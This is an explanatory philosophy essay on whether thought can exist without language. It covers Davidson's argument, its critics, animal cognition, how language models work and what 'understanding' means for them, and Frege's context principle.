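# Whether thought can exist without language, and what follows for machines that process language

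## What is being asked when people ask whether thought needs language?

Philosophers, psychologists and linguists have long disagreed about how far thinking depends on language. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself. Many cognitive scientists today reject that view and hold that speech conveys thoughts a mind can form without it. The debate began with ordinary adult speakers and spread to infants, other animals and people who have lost their language through brain damage. Since about 2020 it has also included computer programs that produce fluent text. The question is hard to settle partly because people who say "thought needs language" mean different things by it.

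### One belief and one sentence

Suppose Maya believes her keys are in the drawer. Her brother asks where they are, and she says, "The keys are in the drawer." Her sentence belongs to English, a public language, meaning one that a community shares. She uses it to assert a proposition, something true or false that a French speaker could equally well assert with "Les clés sont dans le tiroir". That proposition is also the content of her belief. She could instead doubt it or hope that it is true, and philosophers call all such states propositional attitudes. Thinking that has this kind of content is called "propositional thought".

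Longworth's *Concepts and Language* describes concepts as constituents of thought contents, or of a thinker's ability to entertain those contents. To believe that the keys are in the drawer, Maya must be able to think about keys and about drawers. Many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely, a condition that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed and that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls influential. If Maya can think that the keys are in the drawer and that the spoon is on the table, she can think that the spoon is in the drawer. Theorists disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three candidates: symbols in the mind, abilities (such as telling keys from other things and drawing inferences about them), and abstract objects akin to the meanings of words. When studying a creature without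 language, a theorist who thinks concepts are abilities will watch what it can do, while one who thinks they are mental symbols will want to know what goes on in its head.

Sentences and contents do not match one to one. "I live near London" expresses a different content for each person who says it. Longworth also retells Saul Kripke's case of Pierre, a Frenchman who reads in travel guides that "Londres est jolie" and agrees. Pierre later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and denies that "London is pretty", never realising that this is the city in the guides. The two sentences seem to have the same meaning. But Pierre is ignorant rather than irrational, so it is natural to conclude that he has two different thoughts.

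Not everything in a mind is a propositional thought. Dupre (2020), in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, reserves the word "thought" for states of a whole person whose content is a complete proposition and which combine readily with other thoughts in reasoning. Maya's belief about the keys combines with her wish to leave the house and leads her to open the drawer, whereas a tune running through her head does not enter into reasoning in that way. As Dupre points out, animals from arthropods to apes perceive and navigate with inner representations of some sort. There is no reason to suppose that they have a natural language in which to do this.

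### Five claims behind one slogan

The sentence "thought needs language" can express at least five separate claims. They concern order in time, the vehicle of thought, constitution, development, and the order of explanation.

Psychologists can measure whether speakers finish a thought before they pick the words, as common sense suggests Maya does. *Planning to be incremental* describes an experiment in which people answered sums such as 21 + 4 with a short phrase, for example "the answer is 25". When they could take their time, harder sums delayed the start of the phrase but did not make it take longer to say, which suggests that they had worked out the answer before speaking. When they had to speak as fast as possible, the difficulty of the sum also affected how long the phrase took to say, so they were apparently still calculating as they talked. Conversation tends to follow the hurried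 pattern. According to *Timing in Conversation*, speakers can start with only a word or two planned, or with an easy opening such as "Well", and the many pauses and repairs in ordinary talk suggest that they often do.

It is less clear how much of the thought is ready at that moment. *Scope of Message Planning* contrasts two accounts of how someone comes to say "The thief is stealing the painting". On one account, the speaker may start with only the thief in mind, find the noun, and then think about the stealing. On the other, the speaker works out who is doing what to whom before looking for words. Neither account settles what medium people think in. A hurried speaker who says "the answer is" while still working out a sum may be doing the sum in silent words or in something unlike them.

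The claim about vehicles concerns the medium of thought. It holds that Maya thinks *in* words, rather than in images or some inner code, so that her thought just is an English sentence running silently in her head. Dupre treats the identification of thoughts with sentences as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. Introspection gives it a little support, since people do "hear" themselves talking silently, but introspection is a weak guide to how a mind works. Interference experiments are better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports tasks in which people must combine a landmark with the geometry of their surroundings to find their bearings. Keeping their language system busy spoils their performance, while a comparable distraction without language does not. Evidence against the claim would come from people who still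 reason after losing their language, or who have concepts for which they have no word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the strong version, on which all thinking is silent speech, is not widely accepted.

Someone may give up the idea that people think in silent English and still insist that only creatures with a language think. This is the claim about constitution, that being a speaker is part of what it takes to be a thinker. It could be true of Maya even if she pictured the drawer and no word crossed her mind. An animal or infant whose behaviour makes sense only if it has beliefs would be evidence against the claim. But its best-known defender, the American philosopher Donald Davidson, argues from what a belief is, so an opponent has to answer that argument as well as point to behaviour. Defenders also need to specify how much language thought requires. Longworth gives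 the example of a creature that cannot tell the difference between "He showed her the encyclopaedia" and "Him showed she the encyclopaedia". It would fall short of ordinary English, but it is hard to believe that this would make it unable to think.

The developmental claim, that people need language to *acquire* certain thoughts, is more modest, and for some concepts it is close to obvious. Longworth's example is Tuesday. It is hard to see how anyone could have that concept without a system of seven symbols matched to days. Elm trees, an example that goes back to Hilary Putnam, are a subtler case. A person who cannot tell elms from oaks may still have two distinct concepts, because the words link that person to experts who can. A botanist might acquire the concepts without the words, so in this case language is not the only route.

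The natural test is to compare people with different vocabularies. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, studied adults among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, who differ in how far they can count. Their grasp of exact quantities went no further than the number words they knew, and beyond that point they estimated. Yet someone might need number words to learn exact numbers and then calculate without them. Some people with aphasia, a loss or impairment of language through brain damage, keep their mathematical skills, according to *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*. For them, the developmental claim about number can be true while the claim about vehicles is false. But they may not be typical, since the same paper stresses that a high proportion of people with aphasia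 have trouble with numbers, and *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports a strong relationship between language and exact numeracy after brain damage.

The last question is about the order of explanation, which timing experiments and brain scans can't settle directly. It asks whether an explanation of what makes Maya's belief a belief about keys must at some point mention what words mean in a public language. Davies (1996), in *Language and Thought*, calls this a question of analytical priority. Thought has priority if one can explain linguistic meaning by appeal to thoughts, and can explain the content of thoughts without appeal to linguistic meaning. The evidence is how well attempted explanations succeed, for instance whether they are circular or fail to allow for mistaken beliefs. Davies rightly separates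 this question from whether thought or language can exist without the other. Every object with a shape also has a size, but geometry can define a triangle without mentioning size. Similarly, it might turn out that every thinker is a speaker and yet that the explanation of meaning starts from thought.

A separate and better-known thesis is that speakers of different languages think differently. Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that the Hopi of North America spoke and thought about time in a way foreign to Europeans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whorf relied on clumsy translations and inferred how the Hopi think from how they talk, while the Hopi kept calendar strings and used sundials. Researchers still debate the milder idea that a person's language influences thought about space, number or colour. Even if it does, nothing follows about whether a creature without language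 can think.

### Thought first, language first, or neither

Three views dominate the philosophical debate, and each combines several of these claims. On the thought-first view, thought can exist without public language, and words get their meaning from the thoughts they express. The philosopher Paul Grice tried to explain meaning in terms of what speakers believe and intend. Roughly, Maya means that the keys are in the drawer because she intends her brother to believe they are there, partly by recognising that intention. Davies notes that Grice did not explain what gives beliefs and intentions their content, and that most philosophers think his analysis cannot be completed. If they are right, the view's explanation of meaning is in doubt, but thought might still exist without public language.

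Michael Dummett, another British philosopher, took the language-first view that the content of thought has to be explained through the meaning of public language. On this view, an account of what Maya's sentence means cannot appeal to her beliefs and intentions. That leaves little with which to explain meaning, and Davies finds it unsurprising that work in this tradition sometimes leans towards behaviourism, the attempt to describe the mind through outward behaviour alone.

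Davidson held the interdependence view, on which neither thought nor language can exist or be explained without the other. It is easy to accept that speech requires thought. *Thought and talk* (1975) gives the example of someone who utters "The candle is out". The speaker must intend to utter words that are true only if the candle is out, and must believe that these sounds are such words. The converse claim, that thought requires speech, is contested. Davidson also held, as Davies points out, that nobody can find out in detail what a person believes without interpreting what that person says. This claim about knowledge is easier to defend than the claim that thought cannot exist without speech, but does not imply it. If we can never establish exactly what a dog believes, it does not follow that the dog believes nothing.

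### How a language model works

A language model has a lot of language and, on some views, no thoughts, which makes it an unusual test for all of these positions. It is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple numerical units arranged in layers and joined by connections with adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) briefly describes how it runs. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists. A mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for others, so that in "Maya chose the drawer because it locks" the numbers for "it" come to reflect "drawer". The lists at any point in this process are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary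 a probability of coming next. Given "The keys are in the", it might give "drawer" and "car" high probabilities and "although" a probability close to zero. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Training sets a language model's weights. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model merely predicts tokens from the fact that its training began with prediction. Researchers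 have to examine the trained model to find out what it learned to do to meet the training objective.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps with problems that need many steps in sequence, since the model can use what it has already written as input for the next step. Such a model has two candidates for "thinking", the written words and the activations that produce them. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the written steps can be wrong, or even nonsense, when the final answer is right, so the steps are not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

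The leading models of 2026 learn from images as well as text. They are also trained with rewards on tasks such as mathematics problems and programming, where a checker scores each attempt and the training algorithm makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. A system "trained only on words" is therefore a limiting case. Philosophers still have good reason to discuss it, because it isolates what language alone can supply, but conclusions about it do not automatically apply to the systems people now use.

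### What "understand" can mean

Arguments about whether these systems understand language often conflate different senses of "understand". One sense is competent use. A person or a machine understands "The keys are in the drawer" in this sense if it can answer questions about the sentence, draw the right inferences and act suitably on it, even when the wording or the situation changes. Testing it under such changes matters because a single success may come from a memorised pattern. Millière and Buckner mention models that solved advanced mathematics problems but made mistakes on variations of the old riddle about whether a kilogram of metal outweighs a kilogram of feathers. A failure isn't conclusive either, since a system may have an ability but be hindered in showing it.

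A further question is whether the system grasps meaning, that is, whether "keys", as the system uses it, is about keys, and whether the system understands what would make the sentence true. A sceptic can grant that the system always uses language successfully and still deny that it grasps meaning, on the ground that it only relates symbols to other symbols. Some philosophers reply that grasping a meaning could only consist in sufficiently rich use, so competent use and grasp are not separate things. Much of the argument about language models depends on whether that reply is right.

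People also speak of understanding as an experience, the feeling when a difficult sentence suddenly makes sense. That feeling is a poor guide to whether someone has understood, since a reader can have it after misreading a sentence, or follow a dull instruction perfectly and feel nothing. Whether a machine has any such experience is a question about consciousness. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, although in one survey 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The dispute over thought and language concerns competent use and grasp of meaning, and either question could be settled without knowing whether the system is conscious.

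## Why did Davidson hold that only an interpreter of speech can think?

Many philosophers before Davidson had said that thought requires language, but he found remarkably few arguments for it. He tried to supply one in two essays, *Thought and talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). His thesis was that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it can interpret, or understand, another's speech.

Davidson's thesis covers only propositional attitudes such as beliefs, hopes and intentions, which he called "thoughts". He accepted that a creature with none of these could tell colours and sounds apart, learn from experience, and respond to new things as it had learned to respond to old ones. He also did not claim that people think in words. In the 1975 essay, which appeared in Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (2013), he allowed that speakers may have thoughts they can't find words for, and even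 thoughts that no words express. Two thinkers also need not share a language. If the only two speakers in the world spoke Sherpa and English, and each understood the other, both would meet his condition for thought.

### The argument in five steps

Davidson did not number his premises, but the two essays contain an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. A belief is the belief it is because of its place among many other beliefs, and every other propositional attitude depends on beliefs too.
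2. Whether it is true to say that someone believes something depends on how that person thinks of the object, and not only on which object it is.
3. Only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs.
4. To have the concept of belief, a creature must grasp the contrast between true and false belief.
5. Only a creature that interprets another's speech can grasp that contrast.

It follows that only an interpreter of speech can have beliefs, and therefore that only an interpreter can hope, fear or intend anything. The argument depends mostly on steps 3 to 5. Davidson conceded that the first two suggest only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language. Step 4 is hard to dispute, at least if "grasp" does not mean having a theory of truth. Beliefs can be true or false, and someone with no inkling of this would hardly have the concept of belief.

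### Interpreting a stranger

The first two steps grew out of Davidson's account of how people understand one another. He asked how someone with no prior knowledge of a language could work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together from behaviour and circumstances, a task he called radical interpretation. In an example that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, a linguist hears a stranger say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs through the grass. She could guess what the sentence meant if she knew that he believed a rabbit was there, and she could tell what he believed if she knew what the sentence meant, but at the start she knows neither. However, she can often tell that he holds the sentence true, since people usually believe what they assert, and she can note the circumstances in which he does so.

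To get any further, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings, an assumption known as the principle of charity. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, she holds belief constant and solves for meaning. Davidson later divided the principle into "correspondence", by which she treats the speaker's beliefs as largely true, and "coherence", by which she treats them as largely rational. She then tests her guesses on more sentences, aiming for a theory that gives the conditions under which any sentence of the language would be true. The theory has to derive these conditions from a limited stock of words and rules, because people with finite minds understand sentences they have never met before, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* points out.

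Charity in this sense is a requirement for interpretation, not a kindness, because an interpreter who found no coherence in what someone said and did could not decide what any of it was about. Davidson gives the example of a man pulling on both ends of a piece of string. We can easily suppose that he wants to break it. We would need a good deal more evidence to believe that he wants to move it in two incompatible directions.

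Speech matters because other behaviour leaves too many explanations open. If a man raises his arm, he may want to attract a friend's attention and believe that raising his arm will do it, but a different desire paired with a different belief would explain the movement equally well. Even observing many of his actions may not narrow the choice enough. Davidson thought that without something an observer can interpret as speech, the evidence will not support the fine distinctions people make when they say what someone believes.

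### Malcolm's dog

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

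Davidson asks exactly which belief the watcher has found in the dog. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as last time? In a person these would be different beliefs, since someone could hold one and reject the other, much as Pierre thought that Londres was pretty and London was not. It is hard even to make sense of these questions when they are about the dog.

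Davidson argues that the dog must think of the tree in some way, even if we leave that way unspecified and say only that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it. The dog can't think of it as a tree unless it has many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. Davidson gives no fixed list, but holds that without a good number of such beliefs there is no reason to call this one a belief about a tree. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* connects this holism with radical interpretation, in which ascribing a single belief makes sense only against a background of many others.

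Davidson concluded that Malcolm was entitled to credit the dog with a thought only if he had good evidence that it had a language. The story supports only a weaker conclusion. Beliefs plausibly come in networks, but a dog may have its own. It may expect cats to climb, treat some objects as climbable and others not, and remember where cats have hidden before. If so, "tree" is merely a poor translation of whatever the dog has in mind.

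The point about descriptions is also weaker than it looks. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that Davidson infers that beliefs need language from a feature the two share. That would follow only if nothing else had the feature. An inner code that is not a public language might have it, and some behaviour without words seems to show it. A dog may greet its owner and then growl at him when he wears a motorcycle helmet, which suggests that it can pick out one person in two ways without realising that he is the same person. Such behaviour does not show whether a dog has the idea of the oldest tree in sight, but it does distinguish some ways of thinking of an object from others.

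Another reason to think that animals have beliefs is practical, and Davidson took it seriously. We explain and sometimes predict what dogs and even frogs do by saying what they want and believe, and we have no better general method. Davidson replied with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might explain its movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by turning left. This observer might have good grounds for the explanation but would still be wrong. Davidson granted that animals behave much more like people than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of what animals do. The example therefore shows only that a useful ascription of beliefs and desires can be false. To show that such ascriptions are false of dogs, he needed to explain what language provides that thought requires.

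### From having beliefs to having the concept of belief

Davidson's answer begins with step 3, the boldest in the argument. He held that a creature can have beliefs only if it can also be aware of having them. It must have the concept of belief and apply it at least sometimes, though it doesn't need a further belief about each belief, which would start an endless series. The step is bold because a dog seems able to believe there is a cat in the tree without ever thinking about beliefs. Malcolm held that a dog can believe that the cat went up the oak, but that only a creature with language can be aware of believing it.

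Davidson argues for this by considering surprise. Suppose a woman believes that there is a coin in her pocket, then empties the pocket, finds no coin, and stops believing it. Davidson does not count this change of mind alone as surprise. To be surprised, and not merely startled, she has to be aware of a contrast between what she believed and what she now finds, which means she comes to believe that her earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief, so she must have the concept of belief. Davidson adds that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs that step 1 calls for without being open to surprises of this kind. If he is right, every believer has the concept of belief.

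Davidson developed the argument partly in response to a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss about Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. People watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal but still cannot hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thinks this would be strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objects that Weiss's description assumes what Weiss wants to prove, but he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and reflects on them. This is a large concession, because Arthur interprets nobody's speech. If behaviour like his can ever show surprise, the conclusion of Davidson's argument is false.

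The weakest point in the coin argument is its last step, from having many beliefs to being open to surprise. Anyone who believes something can presumably stop believing it, but it does not follow that they can notice they were wrong. A dog might dig where it buried a bone, find nothing, and go dig somewhere else. It would apparently have given up one belief and acted on another. It could do all this without thinking "I was mistaken", and the absence of that thought is no reason to deny that it expected to find a bone.

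Davidson's best reason for asking for more than responses is that beliefs can be correct or incorrect, while responses just happen. He says that mice are good at telling cats from trees, but that they don't have the concept of a cat unless they can make sense of mistaking something else for a cat. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university teaching notes on *Rational Animals*, gives the example of the hammer orchid, whose flower resembles a female wasp and attracts males that try to mate with it. According to the notes, a man fooled in a similar way would have a false belief, but the wasp has no belief at all. Davidson compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The training alone does not teach the child or the dog that the old behaviour was *incorrect*.

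These examples show that responding differently to different things is not enough for belief. But Davidson needs the stronger claim that a believer must know its beliefs can be false. The coin belief is false if there is no coin in the pocket, whether or not its owner ever thinks about truth. Someone could require a believer to revise its expectations when they fail and combine them with its goals in new ways, which the wasp perhaps cannot do, without requiring it to have a concept of belief.

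Roskies attacks the same step by distinguishing three meanings of "the concept of belief." In a demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that another person can have a false picture of the world. Many psychologists think children reach this stage at about four. If they are right, beliefs do not require the concept in this sense, because a child of two or three who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has beliefs already. But some experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs much earlier, before they have much language. If those experiments are right, the concept does not require language. Either way, Davidson loses a premise, either that belief requires the concept of belief or that the concept requires language.

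In an undemanding sense, having the concept of belief means only appreciating that things may not be as one takes them to be. Roskies thinks Davidson had this sense in mind, since he tied the concept to surprise. But infants and monkeys look longer when an event violates their expectations, which Roskies takes as evidence that they are surprised without having language. In an intermediate sense, having the concept means being able to credit oneself or others with states that represent the world. Roskies admits that the evidence about animals is less clear here, but finds no argument in Davidson that a believer must have this ability. On Roskies's diagnosis, the argument looks convincing because readers take the concept in an undemanding sense when they accept that believers need it, and in a demanding sense when they accept that it requires language.

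Davidson could partly answer this objection, because he distinguished surprise from being startled. An infant that looks longer at an odd scene may only have registered a mismatch. A system can compare an expected picture with an actual one, and favour the actual one, without forming any belief about its earlier belief. So the looking experiments do not refute him as directly as Roskies suggests. But this defence makes surprise more sophisticated, which weakens the reason to think that every believer must be capable of it. Davidson seems to have dropped surprise from the argument in later papers, but he still needs a reason why believers must have the concept of belief.

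The philosopher Ulrike Pompe-Alama, in a commentary published alongside Roskies's paper, agrees that the argument fails and suggests why people find it attractive. When people observe themselves thinking, they mostly notice an inner voice, so they mistake the form in which thoughts appear to them for the process that produces them. Pompe-Alama recommends studying the brain mechanisms behind thinking instead, including those humans share with other animals. Pompe-Alama also doubts that words deserve their special status as evidence. If your neighbour says he is saving for a holiday and you then see him walk into a casino where he regularly loses money, you will probably trust his behaviour over his words.

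Roskies replies that Davidson's reason concerned interpretation and relations between people, not inner speech. He could accept that much human thinking uses no words, provided that the thinker has a language. This is fair to Davidson, who said outright that he did not reduce thinking to linguistic activity. Roskies also doubts that brain scans could settle the matter. If language areas were active whenever people thought, the activity might be a by-product of thinking, and if they seemed inactive, the scanner might have missed a weak signal.

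### From the concept of belief to another speaker

Suppose that believers need the contrast between true and false belief. According to step 5, they can get it only by interpreting speech. Davidson explains clearly why interpreting speech is *one* way to get it. If two people disagree about whether a door is locked, each must assume that they are talking about the same door and that one of them is wrong. Anyone who can have such a conversation has the idea of a shared world that beliefs may get right or wrong. Davidson also needed to show that this is the only way to acquire that idea. In *Rational Animals* he admitted that he did not know how to show this, and said only that he could not see how else a creature might arrive at the concept of objective truth.

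Davidson offered an analogy with surveying rather than a proof. As Ludwig (2011) explains in *Triangulation Triangulated*, a surveyor can calculate where an object is by measuring the angle to it from both ends of a baseline of known length. Someone who could never move from one spot would know the direction of many things but not their distance. Davidson suggested that a solitary creature is in a similar position. It may deal successfully with objects, but it can't have the idea of how things are, independently of how they seem to it, without a second creature and language as the baseline between them.

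Later he made triangulation an argument in its own right. A dog salivates when it hears a bell, but the vibrating air at its ears or the firing of its nerves would produce the same response, so we need a reason to say that it is responding to the bell. In *The Second Person*, Davidson answers that we, the observers, naturally group the ringings together and also group the dog's responses together, and the bell is the common cause of our reactions and the dog's. Similarly, when a child says "table" in the presence of tables, the child and an adult both find the tables similar, and the adult also finds the child's responses similar. Without a second creature, Davidson claims, there is no answer to what the first is responding to, and therefore none to what it is thinking about.

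Davidson did not think this kind of triangulation was enough for thought. Fish in a school react to one another's movements, and some monkeys give different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, to which other monkeys respond by hiding, running or climbing, but he credits neither with thoughts. Triangulation does make room for error, however. The teaching notes imagine two monkeys that have each learned to expect a lion when the other screams. If a lion appears in poor light and one monkey reacts as if it were a gazelle, the other has an example of a mistake in front of it. A monkey living alone might also fail to react to a lion, but according to the notes it would never be in a position to think that it had gone wrong.

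It is not obvious why company should make this difference. If the lone monkey can't learn from the lion's teeth that it was mistaken, it seems no more able to learn this from another monkey's scream, which is also just an event that does not fit its expectations. Roskies makes the related point that to learn from another creature that there is a world outside my mind, I must already take that creature to be part of such a world. Roskies also sees nothing in triangulation that requires speech rather than joint action or some other form of communication. Davidson replies that each party must know that the other has the same object in mind, and that this requires communication, but he does not explain why pointing and acting together could never be enough.

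The argument about the bell also has problems. A dog may come to the bell from across the room, from the garden or from behind a closed door. The vibrations at its ears differ each time but the bell is the same, so facts about a single animal seem to favour the bell as the stimulus. Davidson would say that the occasions count as similar only because observers group them that way, but then the same doubt arises about the observers. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, also denies that triangulation settles whether thoughts are about distant objects or patterns close to the body. Montminy adds that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating, not that it must already have done so. If that is all they show, a creature that had always lived alone might still think.

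### Did Davidson deny that animals think, or only that we could know it?

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, proposes a reading that would make these gaps less damaging. On this reading, Davidson meant to show only that we could never confirm that creatures without language have thoughts, not that they have none. Couto's example is a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner comes home. Saying that Fido believes his owner is home explains the wagging, but countless other sets of beliefs would explain it too, and without speech we can't tell which set is correct, or whether Fido is only reacting to a stimulus. Couto concludes that ascribing the belief is justified pragmatically, because it is useful, but gives us no evidence that Fido literally believes anything.

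The reading fits some of what Davidson wrote. He said that we have no good idea how to confirm that a creature has detailed, abstract beliefs if we cannot communicate with it. The reading also fits his method. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes, he habitually investigated the nature of belief by taking the position of a radical interpreter, and what an interpreter can find out is a question about knowledge.

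But it is hard to reconcile with his plainest statements. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson states his thesis as "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language". He mentions having given at least ten talks titled "Why Animals Can't Think", a title he calls tendentious only because his argument concerned creatures without language, not animals as such. In *The Emergence of Thought* he says that dogs do not have beliefs or any other propositional attitudes. And in *The Second Person* he stresses that his point about the stimulus is that without a second creature there is no answer to what a creature is responding to, not that we could not verify the answer.

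The position Couto describes is therefore more modest than Davidson's. Davidson's first two steps lend it some support, but it may still concede too little to animals. Roskies points out that evidence does not have to be conclusive. A rash is a reason to suspect Lyme disease, although some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes. Similarly, flexible and sensible behaviour can be evidence of belief even if it could have another explanation.

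### How could a child learn a first language?

Davidson's conclusion seems to make learning a first language impossible. To learn what "table" means, a child apparently has to think about tables and work out what the adults are talking about. If there is no thought before language, the child can do neither.

Davidson answers that learning begins with something closer to training than to thinking. A child babbles and happens to make a sound like "table" near a table. An adult rewards the sound, this happens again, and before long the child says "table" when there are tables about. For this to work, child and adult must naturally find the same things similar, but the child does not yet need any beliefs. Davidson says that at this stage pointing and naming only set up associations, and that the word does not yet have its meaning for the child. One could train a mouse with suitable vocal cords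 to say "cheese", but it would not understand what it had said. Learning a *second* language is different because the learner already has plenty of concepts. Someone who asks "What's that?" and hears "A cormorant" only needs to find out which of those concepts goes with the word.

On this account neither thought nor language comes first. The child gradually acquires both as its responses become more complex and connected, and as it gets used to people accepting some responses and correcting others. This removes the threat of a vicious circle, but Davidson acknowledged that it does not explain how associations turn into judgements. He observed that we can describe an infant's movements and nerve cells in terms that apply to mindless things, and an adult in terms of beliefs and intentions, but that we have no good vocabulary for a half-formed mind.

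He did suggest a way to mark stages from outside, by how much structure an interpreter has to find in what the learner says. With only names and simple predicates, a speaker has a finite number of sentences, and an interpreter can match them one by one with sentences of her own. Adding "not", "and" and "or" makes the number infinite, but the basic sentences still need no internal structure. To interpret a sentence with a word like "some" or "all", such as "Some dogs bark", she has to connect parts of the sentence with objects in the world. Davidson thought that a speaker gives positive evidence of ascribing properties to things only at this stage. He saw no need to be dogmatic about where on this scale thought begins. This caution is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the dog. If a child can spend months part of the way towards having beliefs, in a condition that we lack the words to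 describe, then some animals may spend their lives in a similar condition, and saying that such an animal "has no beliefs" would be as misleading as saying that it "believes the cat went up the oak".

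## Does Frege's context principle put the whole thought before the words?

Davidson's interpreter starts with whole sentences and only later works out what the words contribute. This procedure owes much to Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), a German mathematician whose logic shaped the modern philosophy of language. In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884), Frege resolved "never to ask for the meaning of a word in isolation" and to look instead at complete propositions in which the word occurs. Philosophers call this the context principle. It seems to support the thought-first view, because if words have meaning only as parts of a whole, a speaker apparently needs the whole in mind before choosing any of them. Whether this follows depends on the meaning of the principle, which Frege introduced to solve a problem about numbers.

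### What does "four" mean?

Frege hoped to show that the truths of arithmetic follow from logic and definitions alone, so he had to say what number words mean. On considering the word "four" by itself, one person may picture four dots and another four apples, and nobody has a distinct picture of 100,000 things. If such pictures were the meanings of number words, arithmetic would be about the contents of people's minds. Frege thought that anyone who ignores the context principle is almost forced into the mistake of treating these pictures as meanings.

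We can't find a number just by examining the things themselves. Frege imagines handing someone a pile of playing cards and asking for its number. The person can weigh the pile without further instructions, but needs to know whether to count cards or complete packs to give its number. Frege concluded that when we state a number, we are saying something about a concept, such as *card in this pile* or *moon of Jupiter*, namely how many things fall under it.

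He therefore turned to complete sentences. "Jupiter has four moons", which astronomers believed at the time, can be rewritten as "The number of Jupiter's moons is four". The second sentence is an identity, in which two expressions stand for the same object. Frege asked when such identities are true. He answered that the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs can be paired off with nothing left over. A waiter who lays one knife beside each plate knows that there are as many knives as plates without counting either. Similarly, "Line a is parallel to line b" can be rewritten as "The direction of a is the same as the direction of b", and someone who understood only the first sentence could learn from it what a direction is.

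Frege saw a gap in this method. The sentence about parallel lines does not settle whether England is the direction of the Earth's axis. Nobody would confuse the two, but a good definition of "direction" should establish that they are different, and the proposed one applies only to identities in which both sides have the form "the direction of ...". Frege found the same difficulty with numbers and went on to define them explicitly. Fixing the meaning of some sentences that contain a word may therefore leave others unsettled.

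### Method, meaning and judgement

Frege worded his principle in several ways. Cariani (2017), in *A Context Principle for the 21st Century*, compares four passages. One forbids *explaining* a word's meaning in isolation, while two others claim that words *have* meaning only in a proposition. The latter claim is hard to believe if taken literally. If someone asks what the name "Michelle Obama" means, we can answer by identifying a certain woman, without first putting the name in a sentence.

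Nearly everyone agrees that Frege meant the principle at least as a rule of method. Stainton explains in *The Context Principle* that someone who wants to know what "one" means should compare sentences such as "One dog died", "One apple fell" and "No dog died", and see what difference the word makes. The rule is useful when a phrase is misleading. In "The king of France is bald", the phrase "the king of France" seems to require a king to stand for. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell started from the whole sentence, which he took to mean that there is exactly one king of France and that every king of France is bald. On this analysis, the phrase affects what the sentence means without standing for anybody. A linguist can follow this rule without any view of what goes on in speakers' minds.

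On a bolder reading, words get their meaning from sentences. Stainton asks what makes the sound "tofu" mean a soybean curd and not a sea lion. The proposed answer is its role in meaningful sentences. Michael Dummett, the British philosopher who defended the language-first view, supported this by arguing that expressions ultimately have meaning because people do things with them, such as asserting or asking. He held that a sentence is the smallest unit people can use in this way, so a word's meaning can consist only in what it contributes to sentences.

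Stainton objects that people constantly do these things with less than a sentence. A man who holds up a letter and says "From Spain" has asserted that the letter is from Spain. This objection removes Dummett's reason for denying that words have some other source of meaning, though it does not show that they have one. Cariani thinks that Frege only had to show something weaker, that a word can stand for an object nobody can perceive or picture. Fixing the truth conditions of the right sentences is one way to ensure that a word stands for an object. Contact with the object may do the same for "Michelle Obama". This modest reading fits the argument about numbers well, since Frege was opposing people who thought that a word without a mental picture must lack content.

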